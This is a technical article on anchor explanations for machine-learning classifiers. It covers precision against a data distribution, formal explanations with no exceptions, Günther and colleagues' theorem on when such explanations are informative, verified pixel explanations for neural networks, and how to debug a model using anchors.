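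That support is weaker than it looks, because the counting study also gives full weight to impossible inputs. The 2018 paper's formal definition allows exceptions, although the sentence Marques-Silva quotes does not. His argument still applies to a user who sees the rule without its precision or a description of D and takes the rule as a guarantee.

The defender's reply also doesn't cover inputs that are rare under D but possible. Suppose a dataset records ten countries of birth, and 90% of the people in it were born in one of them. An anchor that doesn't mention country is always right for those people and right half the time for everyone else. Its precision on the real population is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which reaches the threshold. With all ten countries weighted equally, its precision is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The lower figure doesn't depend on impossible people, and it is a warning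 that the anchor is useless for nine of the ten countries.

If the choice of D explained every failure, anchors should do well when D and the test use the same inputs. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran the anchors method on decision trees at a threshold of 0.95, first with the original data and then, for fairness, with uniformly sampled data, in which every value of a feature is equally likely. The uniform setting removes the mismatch between D and the test, so any remaining shortfall in precision must come from the search and its estimates. In both settings, the method failed to produce explanations that were both precise and short. But this result combines precision with length, and an anchor that is too long isn't a failure in the sense used here.

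In the same experiments, anchors often named features that the tree never checks for the instance. This isn't always a mistake, because if the anchor leaves one of the checked features free, an altered input can take another branch where a different feature matters, and fixing that feature raises the precision. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) cites a similar finding for naive Bayes classifiers, another simple type of model, where the features in anchors did not correlate strongly with the features common to exceptionless explanations.

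### Excluding impossible inputs

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the solver test with impossible inputs removed. They first extracted background knowledge from each dataset, in the form of if-then rules that held for every row of the training data. One such rule is "if the relationship is 'husband', the marital status is 'married'". If K(z) means that an input z obeys all these rules, an anchor passes the new test when

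$$\forall z:\ \big(A(z) = 1 \text{ and } K(z)\big) \rightarrow f(z) = f(x)$$

The solver can now reject an anchor only with a counterexample that breaks none of the extracted rules.

The researchers used 24 public datasets, which became 62 after they divided the numerical features into ranges in several ways. They trained three types of model on each and measured the share of anchors without a counterexample.

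| Model | Without background knowledge | With background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Binarized neural network | 6.6% | 70.1% |

A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first match decides the label. For all three types of model, about two-thirds of the anchors that failed the strict test passed the new one. Most of the failures in tests like the 2019 solver study may therefore come from combinations that never occur in the data. Three of the five researchers behind this study also wrote the 2019 solver study, so this is a large concession.

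Between 26% and 30% of anchors still had a counterexample. The new test also rejects an anchor for a single exception, so these anchors could have a precision of 0.95 or higher. The study did not count how many inputs were exceptions.

SHAP, a method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, did better than anchors, with 92% to 95% of its explanations passing once background knowledge was included. For this test, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues turned its scores into a rule by fixing every feature that pushed towards the prediction. A rule with more conditions leaves fewer inputs that could be exceptions, so SHAP's higher pass rate probably reflects the length of its rules more than an ability to find the right features. Most of the explanations that passed, from all the methods tested, had many more conditions than they needed.

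The background knowledge can also mislead, because a combination missing from the data isn't necessarily impossible. In one of the paper's examples, a small model predicts a high income for anyone married and a low income for any other man who isn't a husband. The instance is a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". The rule "male and not in family" fails for a married man who is not in a family. But every man who is not in a family in the example's six rows of data is separated, so the background knowledge excludes this counterexample and the rule passes. A married man who lives apart from his family could easily apply for a loan, however.

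On held-out data, the extracted rules were more than 99% accurate on average. But each dataset had nearly 2,000 rules, so if each rule wrongly excluded only 0.1% of real inputs, the average input would break about two of them. The wrongly excluded inputs would tend to be unusual, and anchors are most likely to fail on unusual inputs, so the figures of 70% to 74% may be too favourable. They could also be too unfavourable, because the extracted rules don't cover every impossible combination.

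### Which standard suits which use

Precision on real data is the right standard for someone who wants to predict a model's labels for ordinary future cases. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines an anchor's precision as the chance that a random input from the data gets the instance's label, given that it fits the rule. Users can estimate this directly from held-out rows, without the mixed rows that D creates. A counterexample that no customer will ever match is irrelevant for this purpose, and requiring rules without exceptions would make them longer, so they would apply to fewer cases. Because this precision is an average, it should come with separate figures for small groups.

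The standard has to be stricter when people can choose their inputs to get a particular label, as fraudsters and spammers do. An anchor's precision on past data is then poor evidence, because an attacker will look for the exceptions. Any combination of inputs that the system accepts counts as possible. If an online form lets someone enter both "husband" and "never married", the model will label that application, so we shouldn't exclude the combination based on what we know about honest applicants.

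Marques-Silva advises against explanations of this kind wherever trust matters, especially where a failure could be catastrophic. For such systems, an anchor's precision on D is not enough, because even a correct figure of 0.95 allows one failure in twenty. An explanation that has no exceptions is better, provided an expert in the field has checked the background knowledge it relies on. The software of Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues lists the extracted rules an explanation depends on, so the expert has to check only those.

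For images, a guarantee over every possible input would have to hold even when all the pixels outside the explanation are random noise, which could require fixing most of the picture. *FAME* (2026) instead requires that no counterexample exists within a set region around the instance. This helps with questions about small disturbances, such as sensor noise or a slight change in lighting, but not with whether the same patch of pixels would produce the same label in a different photograph.

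## What an imperfect anchor proves about a model

The researchers who searched for counterexamples could query the model or translate it into logic. A refused loan applicant usually has only the prediction and the anchor, and must infer from those how the model treats anyone else. Günther and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper, revised in November 2026, that someone in this position can conclude very little with certainty from an imperfect anchor.

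### When an explanation is informative

The definition starts from what the recipient already knows. Let F be the set of all models the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees that ask at most ten questions. The prediction rules out every model that gives the instance x a different output, leaving the set F_predict. The explanation then rules out every model for which it would be false, leaving F_explain. For an anchor, F_explain contains the models that agree with f on x and for which the rule has exactly the stated precision.

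Now draw a random sample S of n inputs and list all the ways the models in F_predict could label them. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability of drawing a sample for which F_explain allows fewer labellings:

$$P_{S \sim D^n}\big(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

The symbol |_S means that we consider only the models' outputs on the sample. An explanation method is fully uninformative if its explanations never rule out a labelling, for any model, any sample size and (with probability 1) any instance.

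This test is easy to pass. An explanation passes if it specifies the model's behaviour in even a tiny region around the instance, provided that D sometimes produces inputs there. "The model refused you because its output was 'refuse'" is true but fails, because it only repeats the prediction.

### The anchor theorem

Günther and colleagues proved three results about anchors for decision trees. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests an input can go through before it gets a label.

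| Trees considered possible | Precision of the anchor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any depth | Strictly between 0 and 1 | Fully uninformative |
| Depth at most K | Any | Informative |
| Any depth | Exactly 1 | Informative |

For trees of any depth, an anchor with a precision of 0.9999 therefore counts as fully uninformative, just as a rule with a precision of 0.5 does. SHAP is also fully uninformative for such trees, so the problem isn't specific to anchors.

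An invented example makes the proof easier to follow. A lender's model uses two numbers, income and loan size. It rejects an applicant who earns $20,000 and wants to borrow $20,000. The anchor is "income is below $30,000", with a precision of exactly 0.95. On a chart with income along the bottom and loan size up the side, the rule is a vertical strip. Within the strip, incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $30,000 and loans from $0 to $40,000.

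If a random sample of 100 other applicants includes 40 in the strip, the model could approve all 40. A tree would do this if it approved everyone inside certain rectangles and refused everyone else in the strip. Forty of the rectangles are small. Each surrounds one of the 40 applicants and holds 0.01% of the strip's population, so together they hold 0.4%. One larger rectangle, away from the original applicant, holds another 4.6%. The tree therefore refuses exactly 95% of the strip, including the original applicant, so the prediction and the anchor are both correct for this tree.

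The same construction works for any other labelling of the sample, and for a million applicants if the rectangles are made smaller. The anchor therefore cannot rule out any labelling of a finite sample, although it does rule out some models, such as one that approves half the strip.

If the precision is exactly 1, the construction fails at the first rectangle. Even the smallest rectangle contains a positive share of the population, so approving the people in it would bring the precision below 1.

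Limiting the depth also blocks the construction, because checking each rectangle adds to the depth. Checking the 41 rectangles one after another may take about 165 questions. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and the proof uses a sample that needs all of them, leaving none for adjusting the precision. At depth 10 that is 1,024 leaves, a realistic sample size. But an ensemble of 50 trees of depth three is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 150, which can have about 10⁴⁵ leaves, so knowing that its depth is limited is of no practical help in this argument.

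The theorem also assumes that the features are continuous. Suppose a rule leaves five yes-or-no features open, all 32 combinations are equally likely, and the precision is 31/32, or about 0.97. Exactly one combination is then an exception, so the anchor is informative because it rules out every labelling with two or more exceptions. The assumption matters less as the number of open features grows. A sample would need more than about 26,000 different exceptions to contradict a two-condition anchor on the German credit data.

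### More than one anchor

Günther and colleagues extended the negative result to any finite number of anchors that don't overlap, so collecting more of these doesn't help. The small rectangles must fit within the exceptions each anchor allows, and each strip gets its own larger rectangle to bring its precision to the stated value.

Two overlapping imperfect anchors may together imply a perfect rule. Suppose "credit score below 620" is an anchor for refusal that covers 20% of applicants with a precision of 0.975, so its exceptions make up 0.5% of all applicants. "Credit score below 620 and age under 40" covers 10% with a precision of 0.95, so its exceptions also make up 0.5%. Everyone who meets the second rule also meets the first, so the exceptions to both rules are the same people, all under 40. The model must therefore refuse practically everyone with a score below 620 who is 40 or over.

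This deduction needs exact figures. If the first precision were 0.974, some of the older applicants could be exceptions. Anchor software estimates precision from a sample, so its figures can't support the deduction, though they can suggest a narrower rule to test.

### Certain and average-case conclusions

The 2025 version of the paper concludes that, without further assurances from the developer, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations. This is too strong for anchors, because the theorem is about what a recipient can rule out with certainty, and its alternative model is built after the sample is known.

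The answer changes if the model is fixed first and a new input is then drawn from D. If the anchor's true precision for that model is 0.95, the model gives a new input that satisfies the rule the same label with a probability of 95%, however deep the tree is. Among 40 such applicants, the lender's model will approve five or fewer with a probability of 98.6%. The anchor doesn't rule out the model approving all 40, but the chance of that is 0.05⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁵².

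An imperfect anchor is like the knowledge that a coin lands heads 95% of the time. That knowledge doesn't rule out any finite sequence of tosses, so it would fail a test like this one, but it is still useful to anyone betting on the next toss. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of reasoning, where conclusions hold with high probability, to future work.

Information theory gives a more gradual measure. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) uses precision to put a lower bound on the mutual information between a feature and a class, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the class. The uncertainty that remains about a yes-or-no label at precision p is the binary entropy:

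$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Precision | Informative for trees of any depth? | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | No | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | No | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | No | 0.08 |
| 0.9999 | No | 0.001 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 |

If the model refuses half of all applicants, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about its decision on any one applicant. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 removes 0.71 bits of that uncertainty for applicants who fit the rule. If the model refuses 95% of all applicants, the same anchor removes none.

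*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it could improve decisions on a specified task. In the bank example from the first section, the model refused 400 of the 1,000 altered applications, including 77 of the 80 that the anchor covered. Someone guessing the model's label from the overall refusal rate alone should always guess "approve", and will be right 600 times. With the anchor, they can guess "refuse" for the 80 and will be right 674 times. The gain is modest, mainly because the anchor covers so few applications.

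*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies when a program can learn the average label around each input from a labelled random sample, and names anchors as one application. If all inputs share one region, the sample size needed depends only on the accuracy wanted, even if the model could be any function. The average label can therefore be easy to estimate even when individual labels are impossible to deduce. Small, separate regions are harder because the sample has to grow roughly in proportion to their number.

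### When certainty is the right standard

The order of events in the theorem can occur in practice. Suppose a regulator always tests lenders on the same file of 500 applicants, and a lender obtains the file. The lender could train a deep tree to make faultless decisions about those 500 people and whatever decisions the lender likes about everyone else, within the limits of its published anchors. The anchors would all be true, but the regulator would learn almost nothing from the test about decisions for other customers.

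Certainty also matters in a dispute about one person. If a second applicant earns $25,000 and asks whether the lender's model would refuse them, the anchor alone can't settle the question, because the 95% applies to a random member of the strip. Something unusual in this applicant's file may make an exception much more likely.

The average-case argument requires the stated precision to be true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, analysed auditors who pool many decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. The number of queries they need can be very large, especially with many features, and it depends on how local the explanations are. For anchors, locality means low coverage. The average anchor for the neural network that predicts rearrest covered 1.1% of people, so an auditor who wanted 59 matching cases from a random pool would have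 to collect about 5,400. An auditor who can make up inputs and query the model has a much easier job, because they can generate inputs that match the rule.

### What extra knowledge adds

Knowing that a model is simple is the kind of knowledge described in the second part of the theorem. Suppose the applicant in the income example knows that the lender's model uses a single cutoff on either income or loan size. The exceptions must then fill exactly 5% of the strip, all on one side of the cutoff. Only four rules fit: approve incomes above $28,500, incomes below $1,500, loans above $38,000 or loans below $2,000. Whichever rule is right, the model refuses everyone in the strip whose income and loan are both between these limits, which covers 81% of the strip. Without the anchor, the applicant couldn't be certain about anyone whose income and loan both differed from their own, because the cutoff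 could be right next to the applicant's own values.

Knowing the direction of a feature's effect can help almost as much, even if the model is complicated. Suppose that a higher income or a smaller loan never turns an approval into a refusal. If the model approved someone who earns $15,000 and wants $10,000, it would also have to approve everyone in the strip with at least that income and at most that loan. These people make up half times a quarter, or 12.5%, of the strip, but the anchor allows only 5% to be exceptions, so the model must refuse this person. Repeating the argument shows that the model's decision is certain for 80% of the strip. Without the anchor, the prediction and the direction of the effects would make it certain for only a third.

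How much an anchor adds also depends on where its boundary is. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who knows that a hidden model is linear and wants to know whether it uses a particular feature, such as a postcode that could stand in for race. In the worst case, even anchors with perfect precision tell the auditor nothing beyond the predictions. For example, if an auditor knows that a model refuses everyone below some income cutoff, a refusal at $20,000 already implies the anchor "income is at most $20,000". The anchor "income is at most $28,000" is more useful because it rules out every cutoff between the two figures.

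In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, typical anchors significantly reduced the number of queries the auditor needed. The auditor used each anchor to generate extra labelled examples without querying the model again. With a counterfactual explanation, which gives the closest input with a different label, the auditor needed only one query. For a linear model, the direction from the instance to that input shows which features have any weight.

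A provider can also supply the missing knowledge along with the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose a plain-language card that states where an explanation remains valid. In one of their examples, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant, and the counterfactual explanation suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that the suggestion still holds if the applicant saves more than that and doesn't open a checking account, but that other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision. They prove that a counterfactual with a stated region of stability is informative. Stating only that saving more would also work is not enough, because this covers just a line of inputs, and a random input has zero probability of falling on that line.

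The cards were developed for counterfactuals and SHAP, but the idea also applies to anchors. Next to "income is below $30,000, precision 0.95", a card could give a smaller region within the anchor's region where the model refuses everyone. By the third part of the theorem, this would make the explanation informative for trees of any depth. The card should also give the smaller region's size, because a region that covers only incomes within a dollar of the applicant's would satisfy the theorem without being useful.

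The provider can't establish such a region by sampling, because certainty requires a proof based on the model's structure. Even if 10,000 altered inputs all get the same label, the provider can only conclude with 95% confidence that the precision is at least 0.9997, which under the theorem is no different from 0.95.

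## Rules with stronger guarantees and what they cost

To guarantee that every possible input matching an explanatory rule gets the same prediction, a provider has to prove it from the model's structure.

### Dropping features one at a time

The standard algorithm starts with all the features of the instance, which together determine the prediction, and tries to remove them one by one. Suppose a lender's model gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for an old bank account and 1 for having no card debt. It approves anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant with all four features scores 10.

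A program first writes the model as constraints: the score equals the sum of the points, and approval means a score of at least 6. To test whether a feature can be removed, it adds the values of the features that remain fixed and the requirement that the model refuses. A solver then searches for an applicant who satisfies all the constraints. The feature must be kept if the solver finds one and can be removed if the solver proves that none exists.

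| Feature tested | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no card debt | job, home, account | 9 | no refusal possible, drop it |
| old account | job, home | 7 | no refusal possible, drop it |
| owns a home | job | 4 | refusal found, keep it |
| steady job | home | 3 | refusal found, keep it |

The explanation is "steady job and owns a home". One pass is enough because removing other features only adds inputs that could be counterexamples, so a feature that had to stay can't become removable later. A model with n features therefore takes n solver calls.

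The order of the tests affects the result. If the program tests the job first, it can drop the job, because the other three features add up to exactly 6. It then can't drop any of those three. The resulting explanation, "owns a home, old account and no card debt", also has no exceptions and no removable condition, but it is longer and fits half as many combinations of features.

Testing each feature separately and dropping every one that passes would be a mistake. Either the job or the home can be dropped on its own, but if both are dropped, the score can fall to 3.

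Ignatiev and colleagues encode boosted trees with a true-or-false variable for each question in a tree and a constraint for each path, such as "if it has a tail, this tree's score is −0.0547". Each cutoff on a numeric feature gets its own variable. In their zoo model, the algorithm reduces the explanation for a bear from seven features to one, "gives milk". An animal that gives milk gets a score of 0.3615 for the mammal class, and no other class can score more than 0.2853.

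### The price compared with an anchor

Unlike the anchor search, the solver needs the model's trees or weights, which a refused applicant or an outside auditor rarely has.

The solver also takes time, which Ignatiev and colleagues measured on the five datasets they had used to test anchors. When an anchor had a counterexample, they repaired the anchor with the deletion algorithm, testing the features outside it first to keep more of its conditions. They also computed the shortest explanation without exceptions from scratch.

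| Dataset | Finding the anchor | Repairing it | Finding the shortest | Conditions after repair | Conditions in the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.10 s | 0.23 s | 0.37 s | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Income | 0.20 s | 0.41 s | 1.58 s | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| COMPAS | 0.18 s | 0.12 s | 0.23 s | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Rearrest | 0.29 s | 0.29 s | 1.18 s | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| German | 0.39 s | 8.26 s | 63.02 s | 9.0 | 6.3 |

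For boosted trees of this size, an explanation with a guarantee takes little time to compute on four of the five datasets. On the German data, the shortest explanation takes about 160 times as long to compute as the anchor and still has almost three times as many conditions.

Some of the extra length comes from accounting for impossible inputs. In an example from Yu and colleagues' study of background knowledge, four conditions together fix a small income model's prediction for a married man. They are his education, marital status, occupation and relationship ("husband"). If the solver can assume that every husband is married, it can drop marital status.

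### Allowing exceptions but counting them exactly

Between an anchor and an exceptionless explanation is a rule that may have exceptions, but whose precision the program calculates instead of estimating. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define it as a set of features S for which

$$P_{z \sim D}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \ \ge\ \tau$$

The condition z_S = x_S means that z has the instance's values for the features in S. The threshold is τ, as for an anchor, though δ is the usual symbol in papers on this type of rule. The left-hand side is the precision of a rule that fixes exact values. The search usually minimizes the number of features instead of maximizing coverage.

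For a decision tree with independent features, the precision is easy to calculate. The program finds every leaf that an input matching the rule can reach, works out the probability of reaching each one, and adds up the probabilities for the leaves with the right label. For example, the rule might fix feature a at 1 in the three-feature model from the first section, with b and c each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The tree then predicts "yes" if b is 1 (probability 1/2) or if b is 0 and c is 1 (probability 1/4). The precision is 3/4, which is exact because the calculation doesn't use sampling.

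Finding a good rule is harder because the deletion algorithm no longer works. Suppose a fraud model accepts a payment unless exactly one of the card and the delivery address is Norwegian. D draws each country independently from 50 equally likely ones, and both are Norwegian in the instance being explained.

| Conditions | Precision |
|---|---|
| Norwegian card, Norwegian address | 1 |
| Norwegian card | 0.02 |
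| Norwegian address | 0.02 |
| none | 0.9608 |

At τ = 0.95, the algorithm can't remove either condition alone, so it returns both and never finds that the empty rule also passes. This can't happen when an explanation must hold without exception, because removing conditions from a rule that fails can't make it pass.

Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if one set of features must explain the whole model. The set must reach τ on average over all instances, and adding a feature never lowers that average, so the deletion algorithm works again. But a good average can hide individual predictions that the chosen features explain poorly.

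### How hard the search is

Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size in the worst case. For NP-hard problems, the worst-case time of every known algorithm grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The results below come from a summary by Bassan and colleagues and from a direct argument for linear models.

| Model | No exceptions, no removable condition | No exceptions, shortest | Precision at least τ, shortest |
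|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | fast | hard only in the exact count |
| Decision tree | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural network | one solver call per feature | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | NP^PP-hard |

The entries for neural networks follow from the structure of the problem. Finding the shortest explanation without exceptions means asking whether there is a small set of features such that all inputs matching it get the same label. A program has to search through sets, and checking even one is hard. This two-layer structure defines the class Σ₂ᴾ. If exceptions are allowed, the program must count how many inputs keep the label, which leads to NP^PP. Wäldchen and colleagues proved this hardness in 2021 for logical formulas made of "or" clauses joined by "and". These formulas are a simple kind of Boolean circuit, so more general circuits are at least as hard.

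Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that finding a probabilistic rule, which allows exceptions, is NP-hard for decision trees. This holds even if the rule doesn't have to be the shortest and only has to contain no smaller set of features that also reaches the threshold. The same task is fast when exceptions aren't allowed. Allowing exceptions gives shorter rules but can make them harder to find.

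A shortest explanation is easier to find for a linear model because each feature has a fixed effect. The applicant in the points example has 4 points to spare. We let features vary one at a time, starting with those that could lose the fewest points. The first could lose 1 point and the second 2 more, and letting a third vary could bring the total loss above 4. The features still held fixed, job and home, form a shortest explanation.

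The same order works when exceptions are allowed, if every free feature is equally likely to keep or lose its points. Fixing the job and fixing the home give different scores only when the one left free is missing, and fixing the job then leaves one point more. "Steady job" therefore has the highest precision of any single condition, 0.75. For a model with many features and weights of many digits, calculating precision exactly is a hard counting problem. Sampling quickly gives a close estimate, which leaves doubt only about rules whose precision is very near the threshold.

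Neural networks can share some of this simplicity. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds their outputs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, note that finding the shortest explanation with no exceptions for such a model takes a number of solver calls that grows only linearly with the number of features. They prove that this advantage disappears once each small network can take several features, even if the number of features per network is capped at a constant.

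They avoid this by using a stricter standard that checks each small network separately. Suppose two networks share a feature. They output −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is always 1, so the feature can safely vary. The stricter check adds each network's lowest output, which gives −4, so it keeps the feature fixed. The resulting explanations are valid but sometimes longer than necessary.

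### What queries alone can certify

Proving that a rule has no exceptions using queries alone requires querying the model on every input that matches the rule. In the points example, "steady job and owns a home" leaves two yes-or-no features open, so four queries are enough. With 30 such features open, it takes about 1.07 billion queries. If an open feature is continuous, no finite number of queries is enough, because the label could change between two tested values.

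If D is a fixed dataset of 10,000 rows, querying the model on every row gives the exact precision of any rule on that dataset. Bassan and colleagues use this to find explanations for a whole black-box model in a reasonable time. The result is exact only for those 10,000 rows, and applying it to new customers brings back sampling error.

Other query-based methods certify a region around an input with high probability. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) assume a distribution over the region and construct a set of outputs that should contain the model's output with a chosen probability. If that probability is 99% and no output in the set changes the label, the label holds for at least 99% of inputs drawn from that distribution. This is the same kind of claim as an anchor's precision. The label may still change for up to 1%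 of inputs, and an attacker can search for those.

### Certified regions for neural networks

Methods that do use a network's weights usually fix some pixels and prove only that the label can't change while each of the other pixels varies by at most a small amount, ε.

*FAME* speeds up the search by treating the network somewhat like the points model. It calculates bounds that never understate how much each pixel could help a rival class, then frees a group of pixels if their combined effect is too small to change the label. With those pixels free, it calculates tighter bounds for the rest and repeats the process. Because the bounds can overstate a pixel's effect, FAME may keep some pixels unnecessarily. The table compares its results on handwritten digits and traffic signs with those of VeriX+, an earlier method that uses an exact solver.

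| Network | VeriX+, pixels kept | VeriX+, time | *FAME*, pixels kept | *FAME*, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

*FAME* was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and kept fewer pixels on three. VeriX+ uses an exact solver but can still keep more pixels because its result also depends on the order in which it tests them. Choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

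### ViTaX and the comparison with anchors

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX and compares it directly with anchors. ViTaX is meant for cases where one mistake is much worse than the others, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit. The user names the dangerous label, called the target, and ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the target's score. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of pixels from the top of the ranking that can vary by up to ε without the target overtaking the original label.

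ViTaX varies its features and fixes the rest, which is nearly the reverse of what an anchor does. Its guarantee covers only the target label, so the model could still predict a third label.

For the comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted the anchors method to add pixels until precision, estimated from about 500 altered images, reached the threshold. They tested the methods on 100 correctly classified images from each dataset. "Fidelity" measures how much the worst allowed change to the chosen pixels raises the target's score, with a penalty if other labels score higher. To measure "robustness", they kept the chosen pixels fixed and took the others from images of the target class. Robustness is the share of these trials in which the label doesn't become the target.

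| Data and method | Fidelity | Robustness | Time | Pixels or values chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, anchors | 0.11 | 0.94 | 4.1 s | 42 |
| Digits, ViTaX | 0.56 | 0.97 | 11.9 s | 121 |
| Digits, VeriX | 0.16 | 0.99 | 699.9 s | 472 |
| Signs, anchors | 0.57 | 0.56 | 8.7 s | 75 |
| Signs, ViTaX | 0.78 | 0.70 | 47.2 s | 31 |
| Signs, VeriX | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1,536.3 s | 765 |

ViTaX's higher fidelity is weak evidence about the quality of anchors. Fidelity is higher for pixels that push towards the target, and ViTaX selects pixels that do this, while the anchor search looks for pixels that preserve the original label. Robustness is closer to the property an anchor is meant to have. On the digits, ViTaX scores slightly higher on robustness but fixes almost three times as many pixels. On the signs, it has a real advantage because it scores higher while fixing fewer than half as many pixels.

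The anchors' robustness of 0.56 on the signs also shows how much precision depends on D. The search selected anchors for high precision on its own altered images, but the test filled the gaps with pieces of images from the target class, which changed the label to the target in 44% of trials.

ViTaX certifies that the chosen pixels can vary within ε without switching the prediction to the target class. For the same image and ε, a smaller set of pixels therefore means that the guarantee covers fewer changes, although Wang and colleagues count a smaller set as a better explanation. An empty set means that changing even the top-ranked pixel could switch the prediction to the target class, or that the solver couldn't rule this out.

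### The largest models so far

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) applies its algorithm, FaVeX, to a seven-layer image classifier with 17.2 million parameters, one of the largest networks with explanations of this kind. The network has about 230,000 activations, the points where it can switch between two linear pieces, and this number matters more for the solver than the number of parameters. When the solver's bounds are too loose to settle a query, it splits an activation into its two cases and examines each, so the number of cases can double with every split.

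FaVeX saves work by reusing the splits from one query in the next. It was up to 16 times as fast as earlier algorithms on small networks, but many queries on the large network still ran out of time. The usual approach adds every undecided pixel to the explanation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this took about seven hours per image and never established that any particular pixel was necessary. De Palma and colleagues instead label such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

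With this change, an explanation took 74 minutes for a handwritten digit and 109 minutes for a CIFAR-10 photograph, averaged over three images each. The digit explanations contained 457 of the 784 pixels on average. FaVeX found counterexamples involving 207 of these pixels and left 249 undecided. The photograph explanations contained 733 of 1,024 pixels, even though the other pixels could vary by only about 6% of the brightness range. The network had also been trained to be easy to verify, unlike most deployed models.

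Wang and colleagues report explanations in about a minute for deeper networks with up to 694,000 parameters. For these networks they switched to the CP-Star solver, and they cite Hashemi and colleagues' probabilistic method as its source. So the guarantees here are probably of the 99% kind, though the paper describes ViTaX's guarantees as deterministic.

Language models are much further from this kind of proof. Llama 3 8B, for which the standard anchor search took 513 seconds, has more than 460 times as many parameters as De Palma and colleagues' largest network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers on transformers, the type of network behind language models, but limits its proofs to small circuits extracted from them and to a declared set of inputs. It explicitly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

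## How to check and debug a system with anchors

Even a rule proven to have no exceptions can be a bad one. If a lender's model refused everyone from one postcode, that postcode would be a perfect anchor for each of those refusals. To find a fault, someone has to compare the anchors with what the system should do.

This comparison is still necessary when a model has high accuracy on held-out data. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that developers who rely on that measure alone tend to overestimate their model's accuracy. These developers can also miss data leaks, where the data contain clues to the answer that won't exist when the model is in use.

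In an invented example of the procedure, a housing association receives about 1,000 repair requests a week, and a model labels each one "urgent" or "routine".

### Write down what the system should respond to

Before the staff see any anchors, they first list what should and shouldn't affect the label, because it is easy to invent a justification for a rule after reading it. Danger, a loss of heating or water, and a vulnerable person in the home should make "urgent" more likely. Politeness, spelling and the tenant's name shouldn't matter. The staff also write that a sign of danger should outweigh everything else in the message.

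For some systems, a list of expected rules already exists. English grammar provides one for a part-of-speech tagger, a model that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for such a tagger. It labelled "play" a verb after a particle ("to play") or a pronoun ("I play"), and a noun after a determiner ("a play"). These anchors match the grammar, though the one for pronouns is worth testing. If the tagger counts "her" as a pronoun, "her play opened in May" meets the condition, but "play" is a noun there.

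"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" also examines a system that translates English into Portuguese, where "this" becomes "esta" for a feminine noun, "este" for a masculine one and "isso" if the sentence has no such noun. The anchors contained "this is" and the word that "this" refers to, such as "question" (feminine) or "problem" (masculine). The Portuguese word "problema" is masculine even though most nouns ending in "a" are feminine, so the system wasn't just choosing by the noun's ending in that sentence.

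### Choose predictions and compute their anchors

The staff pick 80 messages: 20 that the model got wrong, 20 that it got right with high confidence, 20 near the decision threshold and 20 at random. If there are many errors, it helps to group them first. *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* presents a tool that groups errors with decision trees, which describe the kinds of input a model gets wrong.

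Correct predictions belong in the sample because a model can be right for a bad reason. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that correctly and confidently labelled an Amazon review as negative. According to LIME, the most influential words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Removing some of these words changed the label to positive, and adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review changed its label to negative. Replacing words in the first review with synonyms did not change the label, so a standard robustness test would have missed the fault.

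The staff then compute an anchor for each message several times, using a beam size of 10 and a different random seed for each run. Repeated runs are especially important for long texts, where Lopardo and colleagues found that the search can return quite different anchors for the same model and document.

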